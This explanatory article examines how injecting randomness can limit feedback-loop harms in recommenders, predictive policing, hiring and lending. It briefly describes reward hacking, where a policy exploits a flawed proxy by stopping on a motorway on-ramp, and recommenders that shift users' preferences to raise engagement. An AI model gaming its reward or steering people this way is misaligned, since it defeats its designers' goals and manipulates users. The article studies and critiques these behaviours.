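# Injecting Randomness into AI Outputs to Limit Feedback-Loop Harms

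## How feedback loops form and where randomness can enter

Many AI systems choose what people see, or how an institution treats them, and then learn from what happens next. A video service picks the next clip, a bank's model scores a loan application, or a chatbot answers a question, and the resulting clicks, repayments or ratings go into the data for the next version. A feedback loop forms when a system's outputs change the people or the data it later learns from. Such loops can narrow what people see and keep early mistakes in place. One proposed safeguard is to let chance decide part of the output, so that the system does not always act on its own best estimate.

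Suppose a cooking app has ten recipes and room for one on its front page. In the first week, the app shows each recipe twenty times. By luck, the lentil soup gets three clicks while the others get one or two, so the app gives the soup the front page. From then on, it records clicks only on the soup, because users cannot click on recipes they are not shown. Each time the engineers retrain the model, the log holds more evidence for the soup and nothing new about the other nine, so a recipe that more people would have liked can stay hidden because of a poor first week. This problem is usually called exposure bias. *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options* (2025) adopts a strict standard for resistance to it, requiring that the pattern of past exposure have no effect on the model's long-run ranking.

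Seeing soup in the app every day may also make users like it more than they did, and the log then accurately records tastes that the app helped create. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) sorts loops into five kinds by what a decision changes, and checks the scheme against 24 papers on automated decisions.

| Loop | What the decision changes | Example |
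|---|---|---|
| Model loop | The data for retraining | A hiring system learns about the skills only of people the firm hired; police record crime where they already patrol |
| Individual loop | The person | News recommendations shift a reader's opinion |
| Sampling loop | Who takes part | Non-native speakers give up on a voice assistant that misunderstands them, which leaves only native speakers in the data |
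| Feature loop | The measurements of a person | A borrower's credit score moves after the bank grants a loan |
| Outcome loop | The event that the model predicts | A high predicted risk of default brings a higher interest rate, which makes default likelier |

This distinction affects the choice of remedy. Showing the nine neglected recipes at random gives the model new data immediately, but a few random dinners may not reverse a year-long shift in a user's taste. Research on remedies covers the five loops unevenly. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025), a literature review, focuses on the model loop so that it can compare similar work.

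Some feedback loops are intentional. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes school districts that predict which pupils may fail to graduate and then spend resources on those pupils, hoping to prove the predictions wrong.

### Policies, proxies and optimization pressure

A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to every action the system could take in each situation. A policy is deterministic if it always gives one action all the probability, and stochastic if it spreads the probability over several actions. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes the simplest model of optimization as "arg max", which takes a function from actions to rewards and returns the action with the highest reward. After its first week, the cooking app is an arg max over click rates.

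*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) restates the standard result that in a Markov decision process, the usual mathematical model of step-by-step choice, at least one deterministic policy is always among the best. A system that knows the right score for every action therefore gains nothing by choosing at random. The case for randomness has to rest on something outside that model. The score may be wrong, the system may lack data on options it has not tried, or somebody may be reacting to the choice.

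A proxy is a measurable score that a system optimizes in place of what people care about, such as clicks instead of satisfaction. Proxies are subject to Goodhart's law, often stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Karwowski and colleagues give the example of exams, where marks normally correlate with knowledge of the subject, but students with a strong enough incentive may cheat, which raises their marks without improving their knowledge.

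Optimization pressure is the degree to which a system concentrates its choices on whatever raises the proxy. Karwowski and colleagues quantify it. In one version, they add to the reward a bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its probability, and give the bonus a weight α. They define the pressure as e^(−α), which is close to 1 when α is small and close to 0 when α is large. In another version, the probability of an action is proportional to e^(value/α), so better actions are chosen more often but the others still have a chance. artint.info's *Exploration and Exploitation*, a textbook chapter, uses the same formula and calls the divisor the temperature. At a temperature of 1, an action worth two points less than another is chosen about 14% as often. At a temperature of 2, it is chosen about 37% as often.

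Whether less optimization pressure helps depends on the proxy. Karwowski and colleagues generated many small decision problems, including grid worlds and branching trees, paired each true reward with proxies at varying distances from it, and raised the pressure step by step. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward fell after some point even though the proxy was still improving. In the rest, full pressure on the proxy served the true reward at least as well as any milder setting. The rewards were drawn at random, so 19.3% is not an estimate of how often this happens on a real video service. But the result suggests that a designer who reduces the pressure without knowing how good the proxy is will often sacrifice performance to prevent a failure that would not have happened.

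### Three uses of chance

When the proxy is unreliable, a system can randomize its outputs so that it picks the top-scoring option less often. The temperature formula is one way to do this, and another is the quantilizer, a system that picks at random from the higher-scoring part of a trusted set of actions. This randomness is useful even if the system never learns from it, because it reduces reliance on a score that may be wrong at its extremes.

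Exploration, by contrast, means trying options that the system does not currently rate best, in order to learn about them. An agent that always takes the option it rates highest may miss a better one whose early results were poor, as happened with the nine recipes. In 2015, Sculley, Holt and colleagues warned industry engineers in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* that a model may influence the selection of its own future training data. They considered bandit algorithms, which are built to learn from their own choices, the theoretically correct answer, but said these did not necessarily scale to the number of options in real products. As simpler mitigations, they suggested using some randomization or setting aside a portion of the data that the model cannot influence.

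Exploration alone does not protect people from pressure. Systems usually explore to find the best-scoring option sooner, and if the score is clicks, a system that explores well will find the most clickable items and show them more. In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) found in simulation that a little noise can speed up the drift of users' interests, though larger amounts slow it.

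Randomness can also take a choice away from someone. Computer scientists do this with Quicksort, a sorting method that is fast when its input arrives in random order. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) notes that a version that shuffles the input first is often more robust because it does not depend on the order already being random. With AI systems, the choice may belong to an observer. In randomized response, a random answer sometimes replaces a person's true one, so an observer cannot be certain of the truth from a single reply.

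The system may also make the choice. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, split a deployed model's error into the error it would make on people as they are now and the change in error caused by its own effect on them. A platform can reduce the first part by learning what people already prefer, and the second by steering them toward behaviour that suits its objective. *Performative Power* (2022) argues that a platform with a larger hold over a population has more room to steer it. If a lottery decides who sees an item, the platform cannot use that decision to steer.

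Randomness could also be used to steer people toward a chosen end, however benign. For example, a news service might mix in opposing articles at random to make its readers more moderate. Randomness used as a safeguard against feedback loops has the narrower aim of keeping the system from pushing people in any particular direction. This is hard to achieve completely because someone has to choose the pool the random items come from, and a random draw from a catalogue that is four-fifths football will show mostly football.

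### What a 10% dose changes

Suppose the cooking app adopts an exploration share of 10%, so it picks a recipe at random for one showing in ten and shows the favourite, the soup, the rest of the time. The random draw covers all ten recipes, including the soup, so the soup appears with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 1/10 = 0.91 and each of the others with probability 0.1 × 1/10 = 0.01. *Multi-arm Bandits* (2026), a set of McGill University course slides, reproduces a standard textbook test with the same limit. In that test, which has ten options, a learner that explores 10% of the time never selects the best option more than 91% of the time. A learner that explores 1% of the time improves more slowly but would eventually overtake it.

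If the app is busy, showing each neglected recipe 1% of the time gathers plenty of data. Over 100,000 showings, each of these recipes appears about 1,000 times. If a recipe's true click rate is 5%, the app's estimate will typically be off by about 0.7 percentage points, and over ten million showings by about 0.07. More traffic improves the estimates for the alternatives, but it doesn't reduce the pressure on a single user, who still sees the soup 91 times in 100.

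To bring the soup down to half of all showings, the app would need an exploration share of about 56%. If people click on the soup 10% of the time and on the other recipes 5% of the time, a 10% share lowers the overall click rate from 10% to 9.55%, a loss of less than a twentieth. A 56% share lowers it to 7.5%, a loss of a quarter. A small exploration share that works against the model loop and loses few clicks may therefore do little about the individual loop, and a share large enough to address the individual loop would lose enough clicks to cost the app a significant amount of money.

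A simple model from De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, makes the same point about opinions. A reader's opinion x lies between 0 and 1, and every article moves it some fraction α of the way toward the article's stance r:

x(next) = (1 − α)·x + α·r

To gain engagement, the system shows articles with stance 1 to anyone above 0.5 and articles with stance 0 to everyone else. Without randomness, a reader who starts at 0.55 drifts all the way to 1. If 10% of articles instead have a stance drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the average stance the reader sees is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. The reader's opinion hovers around that value unless a run of random articles pushes it back below 0.5, so the reader still moves almost nine-tenths of the way to the extreme. At a 20% share, the opinion settles at about 0.90. De Pasquale and colleagues describe this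 kind of randomization as crude because a random article may be of little interest to the reader. They expect a better trade-off from a ranking that guarantees each viewpoint some minimum exposure and otherwise picks the most relevant items.

### The probability-ratio bound

A promise to limit optimization pressure needs a reference distribution to compare the system with. This is a set of probabilities over outputs, such as how likely a human editor would be to pick each article. A probability-ratio bound limits how many times more likely the system can make an outcome than the reference distribution does. Suppose an editor would pick a certain misleading article once in 10,000 picks. Under a bound of 10, the system can pick it at most once in 1,000, however many clicks it is expected to get. Nobody has to identify the article as misleading beforehand, since the limit applies to every outcome.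 But the bound gives less protection when the editor makes more bad picks. If the editor picks misleading articles one time in 20, a bound of 10 lets the system pick them up to half the time.

By this measure, a small exploration share does little to stop the app from favoring one item. Compared with an even draw from ten recipes, always showing the top-ranked recipe (arg max) makes the soup 10 times more likely to appear, and choosing at random 10% of the time only lowers that to 9.1 times. With a million items in the catalogue, the same 10% share still lets one item be about 900,000 times more likely than in an even draw. Capping the ratio at 2 in the cooking app would limit the soup to 20% of showings.

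The ratio may be the right quantity to watch. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) finds that systems which exploit a flawed reward usually do so through behaviour that is very rare under the base policy. In its traffic example, the exploit involves stopping indefinitely on a motorway on-ramp, which human drivers hardly ever do. The paper proposes penalising the average ratio between the new policy and the base policy, and *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) works with the same quantity. Penalising the average restrains the policy less than capping the ratio would, because an outcome that goes from one chance in a million to one in a thousand becomes a thousand times more likely but adds only 1 to the average.

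### Four questions for any proposal

A proposal to randomize an AI system's outputs is hard to judge until its designers have specified, among other things, what chance decides and which feedback loop that weakens. Chance may decide which item appears on a front page, which of several candidate answers is given, what data a user reveals, or whether anybody sees a forecast. Fresh data on neglected options helps weaken the model loop, while the individual loop responds only to a change in what people encounter from day to day.

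The third question is what the designers can guarantee or have measured. A probability-ratio bound holds for any proxy, provided the reference distribution is sound. A simulation result holds for the behaviour its programmers assumed, and a live trial result holds for the users and period it covered. The last question is how much the randomness reduces helpfulness or predictability, and for whom. In the cooking app, users who open the front page on a random draw give the other nine recipes another chance to be chosen, but most of those users would have preferred to see the soup.

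## Police patrols and scarce places, where decisions create their own data

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to suggest where a police department should send its officers. Some of those records come from residents who call the police. Others exist only because an officer was there to see something, and these create a feedback loop because the software's suggestions affect where officers are. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) built a small mathematical model of this loop in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*. The officer in the model already decides by chance where to go, but the patrols still drift away from the true pattern of crime.

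### An officer, two areas and an urn

A precinct has one officer and two areas, A and B. An urn holds one ball for each crime on record, red for A and black for B. Each morning the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching area. The officer finds a crime with probability λ_A when patrolling A and λ_B when patrolling B. If the officer finds a crime, a new ball of that area's colour goes into the urn, but no ball is added for the area without a patrol. The aim is proportional policing, so an area with 30% of the crime should get 30% of the patrols.

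Ensign and colleagues show that even when crime is equally common in both areas, the urn settles at a random mix of red and black rather than half and half. The mix is drawn from a beta distribution whose shape depends only on the balls in the urn at the start. With one ball of each colour, every final mix is equally likely, so there is an even chance that one of the areas ends up with more than three-quarters of the patrols. A chance run of red balls in the first weeks sends the officer to A more often, the extra visits add more red balls, and nothing corrects the imbalance. Once the urn holds thousands of balls, each new one hardly changes the proportions, so the early imbalance becomes permanent.

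With unequal crime rates, the final mix no longer depends on luck, but it is worse. Let x be the red share of the urn. The officer visits A with probability x, so a day ends with a new red ball with probability x·λ_A and a new black one with probability (1 − x)·λ_B. The red share of new balls is therefore:

x·λ_A / (x·λ_A + (1 − x)·λ_B)

If the crime rates are 10% in A and 11% in B, the correct share of patrols for A is 10/21, or 47.6%. When the urn is half red, 47.6% of new balls are red, which matches the correct share. But once the new balls bring the whole urn down to 47.6% red, only 45.2% of the next ones are red, and the share keeps falling. Ensign and colleagues prove that in the long run all the patrols go to B.

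The long-run outcome can take a very long time to arrive. If the urn starts with 100 balls of each colour, A typically still gets about 40% of the patrols after 16,000 recorded crimes, and an officer making one visit a day would need some four centuries to record that many. A's share falls faster when the gap between the crime rates is wider. It also falls faster when the software discards old records, because each new record then counts for more.

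This officer's policy is stochastic, but that doesn't help because past records set the odds. As A's share of the records shrinks, A gets fewer of the visits that could correct it. If the officer tossed a fair coin every day instead, the records would converge on the true rates. With a 10% exploration share, the officer tosses a fair coin one day in ten and uses the urn on the other nine. When the crime rates are equal, this brings the patrols back to an even split. At rates of 10% and 11%, it stops the slide when A gets about 32% of the patrols, still well short of 47.6%. The random visits keep A in the data, but each recorded crime still has the same weight in the urn, however heavily its area is patrolled.

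### Matching the records to the patrols

Ensign and colleagues' repair leaves the officer's draw alone and changes what goes into the urn. When the officer finds a crime, they draw a second ball, and add the new one only if the second ball has the other colour. A crime in A then enters the records with probability 1 − x, and a crime in B with probability x:

- chance of a new red ball = x · λ_A · (1 − x)
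- chance of a new black ball = (1 − x) · λ_B · x

Both lines contain the factor x(1 − x), so new balls arrive in the ratio λ_A to λ_B whatever the urn holds, and the mix converges on the true ratio of crime rates.

Suppose that 90% of visits go to A and 10% to B, and that one visit in ten to either area turns up a crime. In 1,000 visits, officers find 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. The rule keeps 10% of the records from A and 90% of those from B, leaving nine from each and discarding the other 82.

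Inverse-probability weighting corrects the same imbalance without discarding any observations. It divides each observation by the probability that the system would make it. The 90 crimes in A count as 90/0.9 = 100, and the 10 in B as 10/0.1 = 100. The method goes back to a 1952 paper by Horvitz and Thompson on surveys that sample some people more often than others, and Ensign and colleagues describe their rule as a variant of it. The same weighting makes data from random exploration in video feeds usable. It is also used to score decision markets, where forecasts influence the choice they are about.

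Weighting can't make up for thin data. B's estimate rests on ten crimes, so one crime more or less moves it by 10%, while the same change moves A's by about 1%. If officers never visit B, there is no data to weight. Randomness gives every area a chance of a visit that is above zero and known in advance. A department loses this guarantee if it always sends its officers to the areas with the highest predictions, which is how Ensign and colleagues describe the normal use of such software.

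### Oakland and the end of PredPol

PredPol was the best-known of these products. Its model treated crime somewhat like earthquakes, with each incident raising the predicted rate nearby for a while. In 2016 Kristian Lum and William Isaac simulated what would happen if police in Oakland, California, used it to look for drug crime. They compared its predictions with an estimate of actual drug use based on public health surveys, and found that it would repeatedly send officers to the same neighbourhoods.

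Ensign and colleagues reused their data and code. The Oakland area with the most police records had 609 recorded incidents, while an area they picked at random had 7. Estimated drug use differed much less, at 3.69 incidents a day in the first area and 2.36 in the second. They ran the urn model 1,000 times, each for 1,000 simulated days, with old records gradually dropping out. They compared the area with the most records to the one with the second most and to the random one. The table gives the share of patrols sent to the area with the most records. The figures for mixed records, which give equal weight to residents' reports and officers' discoveries, follow from the formula in their paper.

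| Busiest area compared with | Correct share | Officers' discoveries only | Mixed records | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second busiest area | 56.7% | near 100% | about 60% | near 56.7% |
| Random area | 61.0% | near 100% | about 66% | near 61.0% |

Reports from residents therefore remove most of the error in this model. But the model assumes that residents report crime at its true rate wherever they live and however many officers are around.

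The researchers also tested PredPol's own prediction method. Each simulated day, the method was trained on the previous 180 days of records, and police were sent to one of two areas with probability proportional to its predictions. In 300 year-long runs, the predictions varied wildly from run to run and did not settle at the correct shares. When the researchers filtered the incoming records by the same rule as in the urn, the predictions fluctuated around the correct shares, though still with a lot of noise. The filter did not require changing the software, so a department could apply it to a product whose code it cannot inspect.

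All of this assumes that officers discover crime in proportion to how much there is. Suppose two areas have the same amount of drug use, but in one it happens indoors and officers notice half as much of it. The repaired urn would send two-thirds of the patrols to the other area, because the filter corrects for how often officers visit but not for how much they notice. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their repair may fail if this assumption is false.

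PredPol renamed itself Geolitica in March 2021. The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021), a news investigation, analysed 5.9 million predictions that the company had given to 38 agencies over nearly three years. Some customers had already switched the predictions off and were setting their own patrol areas, according to the company's account in Santa Cruz Works' *Geolitica*. The Markup's later *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) checked 23,631 predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, and found that fewer than 100 matched a reported crime. It also reported that Geolitica would close at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, a larger police technology company, hired Geolitica's engineers and took over its customers, but told The Markup that it had not bought the crime-prediction code. SoundThinking (2026) still lists patrol management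 among its products.

Plainfield's officials said they had never used the predictions to direct patrols. If that is true, the software created no feedback loop there, because its output did not affect where officers went. The evidence for runaway patrols comes from proofs and simulations, and the repair has not been tested in the field either.

### Why hold a lottery for jobs and loans

Banks and employers have the same gap in their records. A bank, for example, never learns whether the people it turned down would have repaid. In *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024), Jain, Creel and Wilson argue that organizations should often make such decisions partly by lottery.

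Their main argument is moral and comes from the philosopher John Broome. In his account, a person has a claim to a good when fairness, not just overall benefit, is a reason to give it to them. If two patients need the same kidney equally badly, both have a claim, and a hospital that picks one of them overrides the other's claim. A lottery gives both patients a real chance, which Broome considers the next best thing to getting the kidney. If one claim is slightly stronger, he finds it implausible that the other person should have no chance, so he proposes a lottery weighted by the strength of the claims.

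Jain and colleagues add that a deterministic rule becomes more troubling when many organizations use it. Suppose 20 firms each interview a quarter of the applicants. If they choose independently at random, about 0.3% of applicants get no interview anywhere. If they all use the same ranking, 75% get none. Researchers call reliance on one algorithm, or on very similar ones, algorithmic monoculture. Buying from different suppliers only partly avoids it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports a simulation in which each firm ranked real résumés with a randomly chosen language model. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants still got no interview, because the models tended to make the same mistakes.

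The effect is weaker in data from actual hiring. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records of about 4 million applications to 156 employers, all screened by pymetrics, a company that scores applicants on short computer games. Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4% got a negative recommendation for all ten, more than expected by chance. Applicants would have to apply for 25 positions to bring the chance of getting only negative recommendations below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent. Because pymetrics kept game results for 330 days and its models were deterministic, someone who applied to a second employer using the same model within that period would get the same recommendation.

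It is less clear that lotteries would leave fewer people out. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) point out that with 100 candidates and 90 jobs, ten people end up without a job however the firms choose. A lottery only changes which ten people miss out. Hedden and Raghavan also note that Broome gives no real argument for weighted lotteries beyond finding them plausible, and suggest that fairness may simply require giving the job to whoever has the strongest claim. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concludes from its model of a hiring market that monoculture does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare.

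These are good objections to the idea that lotteries create opportunities, but they are less convincing about people who lose out year after year. Hedden and Raghavan reply that any decent algorithm will update its ranking when a candidate gains new credentials or does well in a job. But somebody without a job has no recent performance to show, and Jain and colleagues have this situation in mind when they write about early refusals leading to later ones.

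The two sides mostly agree about lost learning. Hedden and Raghavan consider it perhaps the most compelling objection to monoculture. A good candidate whom the first few recruiters scroll past can drop out of a hiring platform's results, like the neglected recipes in the cooking app. In one of their simulations, 1,000 people took turns choosing between two options, and each picked the one with the better record so far. The group failed to identify the better option more often when everyone shared a single record than when separate groups kept their own. Hedden and Raghavan add that even a little randomness can be enough to restore learning, so a single algorithm that includes some may do as well as many different ones.

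### What a weighted lottery costs

In the simplest weighted lottery, an organization draws one person at a time, with each person's chance proportional to their score, and removes each winner before the next draw. Jain and colleagues also propose a partial lottery, which gives some places to the top scorers and draws the rest from people near the cut-off.

Suppose a bank can make three loans and has six applicants, whose chances of repaying are 95%, 90%, 80%, 70%, 50% and 15%. If it lends to the top three, it can expect 2.65 repaid loans. In a partial lottery, it lends to the top two and draws the third from the next three, whose chances of winning are 40%, 35% and 25%. The drawn loan has a 69% chance of being repaid instead of 80%, so the expected total drops to 2.54, about 4% lower. A weighted lottery for all three loans among all six applicants lowers the expected total to about 2.29,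 nearly 14% below lending to the top three, partly because the applicant with a 15% chance of repaying sometimes wins.

In return, the bank sees how an applicant it would otherwise have rejected handles a loan. It knows that the applicant at 50% had a one-in-four chance of getting the loan, so it can count that result four times when it retrains its model, a method called inverse-probability weighting. The bank learns nothing from the partial lottery about the applicant at 15%, who had no chance of being drawn.

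The losses on real data were smaller than in this example. Jain and colleagues used Swiss records to simulate giving job-search help to the quarter of unemployed people most likely to stay out of work for a year. Of the people their models selected, 63% did stay out of work that long. Filling half of the places by lottery among people near the cut-off lowered that share by 0.8 percentage points. The loss was small because the models did not distinguish well between people just above and just below the cut-off, and it would be larger with a more accurate model.

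In *Allocation Multiplicity*, Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test with places in a hospital care programme and found a loss of around 1%. They also tried the alternative of training many models with nearly equal accuracy, as if each hospital used a different one. Between 10% and 30% of the qualified patients got no place under any of the models. The models disagreed about some patients, but all of them rated certain qualified patients low. Only a draw gave more of those near the cut-off a chance of a place.

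### Luck, reasons and responsibility

One objection is that luck should not decide who gets a job. The philosopher Brad Hooker made a similar argument against Broome, saying it would be very unfair if a patient who stood to lose only a finger won the medicine in a weighted draw over one who stood to lose their life. Jain and colleagues answer this with the partial lottery, which keeps very strong and very weak claims out of the draw. Near the cut-off, luck already affects decisions through the choice of reviewers or training data. *Allocation Multiplicity* adopts the view that a decision rule is arbitrary only if it fails to serve the decision-maker's purposes, and by that definition a draw between equally good candidates is not arbitrary.

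A badly designed lottery can bring the arbitrariness back, however. Several research funders, including the Swiss National Science Foundation, already use partial lotteries for grants. Typically they fund the best proposals, reject the worst and give those in the middle equal chances. Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2026), in *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection*, tested two existing designs on real review scores and found that a one-point change in a single review could shift an applicant's chance by more than 0.3. They propose a clipped linear lottery, in which the chance rises steadily with the score u:

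chance = w · u + b, with anything below 0 set to 0 and anything above 1 set to 1

The funder picks the slope w, and b is then set so that the chances add up to the number of grants. In their example, with four proposals, two grants, w = 2 and b = −0.6, a proposal scoring 0.4 has a 20% chance and one scoring 0.7 has an 80% chance. Proposals scoring below 0.3 have no chance, and those above 0.8 are certain to win. With these settings, their theorem limits the expected loss in total score to 0.125 for any set of reviews, while a plain draw could lose as much as 1.

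Applicants may also want a reason for a refusal, and "you lost the draw" doesn't tell them what to improve. A funder using the linear rule can at least tell them their score and the chance of funding it gave them. Many rejected applicants now learn less than that, but this still doesn't explain the score. Goldberg and colleagues also cite funders who adopted lotteries to save time, since panels no longer have to argue over small differences between proposals near the cutoff.

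A lottery could make it harder to hold anyone accountable for hiring decisions. In a lawsuit against Workday, which sells hiring software, more than 15,000 people have joined a group claim of age discrimination. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that the company replied in November 2026 that its customers configure the tools and that it made none of the decisions. With a lottery, both the vendor and the employer could also blame the draw. The remedy is for the employer to record every applicant's chance before the draw, so that an auditor can compare the chances of different groups directly.

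Such an audit would matter because a lottery weighted by biased scores gives people biased chances. When Bommasani and colleagues pooled all the pymetrics positions, they found no racial gap large enough to cause concern under US guidelines. But when they tested positions separately, 10.6% of those they could test for Black applicants fell short of the standard. Jain and colleagues suggest retraining a model several times on different samples of the data and giving a chance to anyone whom at least one version ranks above the cut-off. This helps people whose scores depend on the sample, but not those whose scores are too low in every version.

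Jain and colleagues would not use lotteries in criminal justice, where a court must judge each defendant on the facts and not in comparison with others. Random patrols affect the people who live where officers go, even though they don't decide anyone's guilt. The criminologist David Weisburd told The Markup, "If you send the police somewhere, bad things could happen there." When a police department randomizes patrols to learn about local crime rates, some residents face extra stops.

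## Random recommendations and users whose interests drift

In the urn model of policing, crime rates are fixed, so a department that corrects its records also corrects its patrols. By contrast, a video feed can change the tastes it measures, because people may grow fonder of what they keep seeing. Jiang and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, modelled this feedback loop for individual users in 2019. In their model, random recommendations slow the drift in a user's interests but do not stop it.

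### Interest that grows with each click

A user's interest in an item is a number μ, positive if they like the item and negative if they don't. The chance that they click on it is:

1 / (1 + e^(−μ))

This gives a click probability of 50% at an interest of 0, 73% at 1 and 95% at 3. Each click raises the user's interest by a fixed amount, and each ignored item lowers it by the same amount. At an interest of 0, the rises and falls cancel out on average. Above 0, clicks are more likely than non-clicks, so interest tends to rise, which makes the next click even more likely.

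Suppose the increment is 0.01 and interest starts at 1. After 500 showings, interest has typically reached about 5, and the user clicks more than 99% of the time. If interest starts at −1, it typically falls to about −5, and the user hardly ever clicks.

Jiang and colleagues measure drift as the distance between a user's current and original interests, which is the square root of the summed squared changes over all items. They call the interests weakly degenerate if this distance eventually exceeds any given limit, even if it later shrinks again, and strongly degenerate if it eventually stays above any given limit. They prove that interest in any item the system never stops showing is strongly degenerate if the change at each step has a maximum size, high interest tends to rise by at least some minimum amount, and low interest tends to fall by at least that amount.

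In Jiang and colleagues' simulation, each item has its own increment, drawn at random between −0.01 and 0.01. For about half the items the increment is negative, so a click lowers interest, as when a listener tires of a song. Interest in these items keeps returning toward 0. They write that interest in every item goes to infinity under this rule, but their strong theorem covers only the items with positive increments.

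### Five recommenders compared

The simulated catalogue had 100 items, and each recommender showed five of them per round for 5,000 rounds. The five recommenders ranked as follows, from fastest to slowest drift, averaged over 30 runs.

| Recommender | How it picks the five items |
|---|---|
| Optimal Oracle | Knows every item's increment and shows the items with the largest |
| Oracle | Knows the user's current interest in every item and shows the items with the highest |
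| Thompson sampling | Makes a random guess at each item's click rate, in line with past clicks, and shows the highest guesses |
| Upper confidence bound (UCB) | Shows every new item once, then adds a bonus to the scores of items it has rarely shown |
| Random | Gives every item the same chance |

Under every recommender except the random one, both the items displayed and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to the five items that clicks reinforced most. Although UCB doesn't use randomness, it caused less drift than Thompson sampling, which does, because UCB has to try every item in the catalogue. In this model, drift depended more on how widely a recommender varied the items it showed than on whether it chose them randomly.

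An approximation in the paper shows how much a random feed helps in the long run. Suppose that interest in each item moves by the same amount d whenever the item appears. A recommender that has settled on five items moves those five interests by d in every round. A random recommender shows each of the 100 items in one round out of 20, so it moves all 100 interests by an average of 0.05d. The distance from the original interests then grows as follows:

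- the same five items: √(5 × d²) ≈ 2.2d per round
- five random items: √(100 × (0.05d)²) = 0.5d per round

But if the changes are added up item by item, both recommenders move the user's interests by 5d per round. The random feed spreads its influence over the whole catalogue, and the distance measure gives more weight to a few large changes than to many small ones. That weighting makes more sense if the worry is that users go to extremes than if the worry is that the feed influences them at all.

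Randomizing only some rounds gives only part of the benefit. Under the same assumptions, a recommender that shows five random items in 10% of rounds and its five top-ranked items in the rest still moves the user by about 2.0d per round. If half the rounds are random, it moves the user by 1.2d per round.

### Why a little noise speeds up the drift

Jiang and colleagues added random noise to the Oracle's scores and ran it for 20,000 rounds. They found that a little noise sped up drift, while more noise slowed it.

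The Oracle ranks items by the user's current interests, without information about which interests can grow fastest. For example, a feed might have one place and two items. Interest in item A is 1.0 and barely changes, while interest in item B is 0.9 and has an increment of 0.01. Without noise, the Oracle shows A forever and the user's interests hardly change. If engineers add noise of up to 0.1 in either direction to both scores, B appears about one time in eight at first. Each showing raises interest in B by about 0.004 on average, so B typically overtakes A after a few dozen showings and replaces it in the feed. The noise helps the recommender find the item with the greatest potential for runaway interest. Much larger noise keeps reshuffling the ranking, so no item holds its place for long.

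An engineer who adds a little randomness to a feed as a safeguard could therefore make things worse. But the effect depends on the recommender. Thompson sampling and UCB already explore, and the paper reports the test with added noise only for the Oracle.

### A catalogue that keeps growing

If a feed draws on a fixed catalogue and runs forever, it must show some item infinitely often, and a user's interest in that item may then drift without limit. Jiang and colleagues conclude that preventing this requires the catalogue to grow at least in proportion to time. The system can then limit how many times it shows each user the same item without running out of items to show.

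They tested three growth rates over 10,000 rounds and tracked the largest change in interest in any single item. The number of showings in the table is calculated from their growth formula. It is the average under random recommendation for an item that was in the catalogue from the start.

| Growth | Items after 10,000 rounds | Showings per original item | Recommenders whose drift stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
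| None | 100 | 500 | None |
| Square root of time | 600 | about 128 | Random, and nearly UCB |
| Proportional to time | 50,100 | about 6 | Random, UCB and Thompson sampling |

The random recommender's drift does not stop under square-root growth. The expected number of showings keeps rising, so the flat curve in the simulation reflects very slow drift. Both Oracles drifted at every growth rate because they can keep showing the same items however many new ones arrive. A growing catalogue therefore protects users only if the recommender gives new items a chance of being shown. It also depends on creators continuing to produce items, and random exposure may change what they make.

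### A random feed as the point of comparison

To measure how far a recommender has shifted someone's interests, researchers need to estimate how those interests would have changed without it. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues would ideally compare the user with someone who could see everything in the catalogue and choose freely. Since nobody can do that, they approximate it with a random feed and call the changes that happen under that feed natural preference shifts.

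In the simulation, preferences and videos are directions on a circle, and a user enjoys a video more the closer its direction is to their own. Users start at around 130°. They tend to adopt preferences they expect the feed to satisfy, and their choices are more predictable near 80° and especially near 270°, so a recommender can increase engagement by moving them to these areas. A recommender trained to maximise long-term engagement moved most users to one area. One that optimised only for the next choice did the same to a lesser degree.

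Carroll and colleagues score a recommender by how much users would have enjoyed the same videos if their preferences had been different. Suppose a recommender has moved a user's preferences from 130° to 270° and now shows them videos at 270°. These videos match the user's current preferences perfectly and score 1, but they would have scored −0.77 under the user's preferences at 130°. The table gives average total scores under three sets of preferences.

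| Recommender | Current preferences | Original preferences | Preferences under a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, trained on all three scores | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender produced the most engagement of the three. Training it on all three scores removed most of the unwanted shift but lowered its engagement by about 30%. That is a large loss for a company that sells advertising, although the resulting engagement was only 8% below the short-sighted recommender's.

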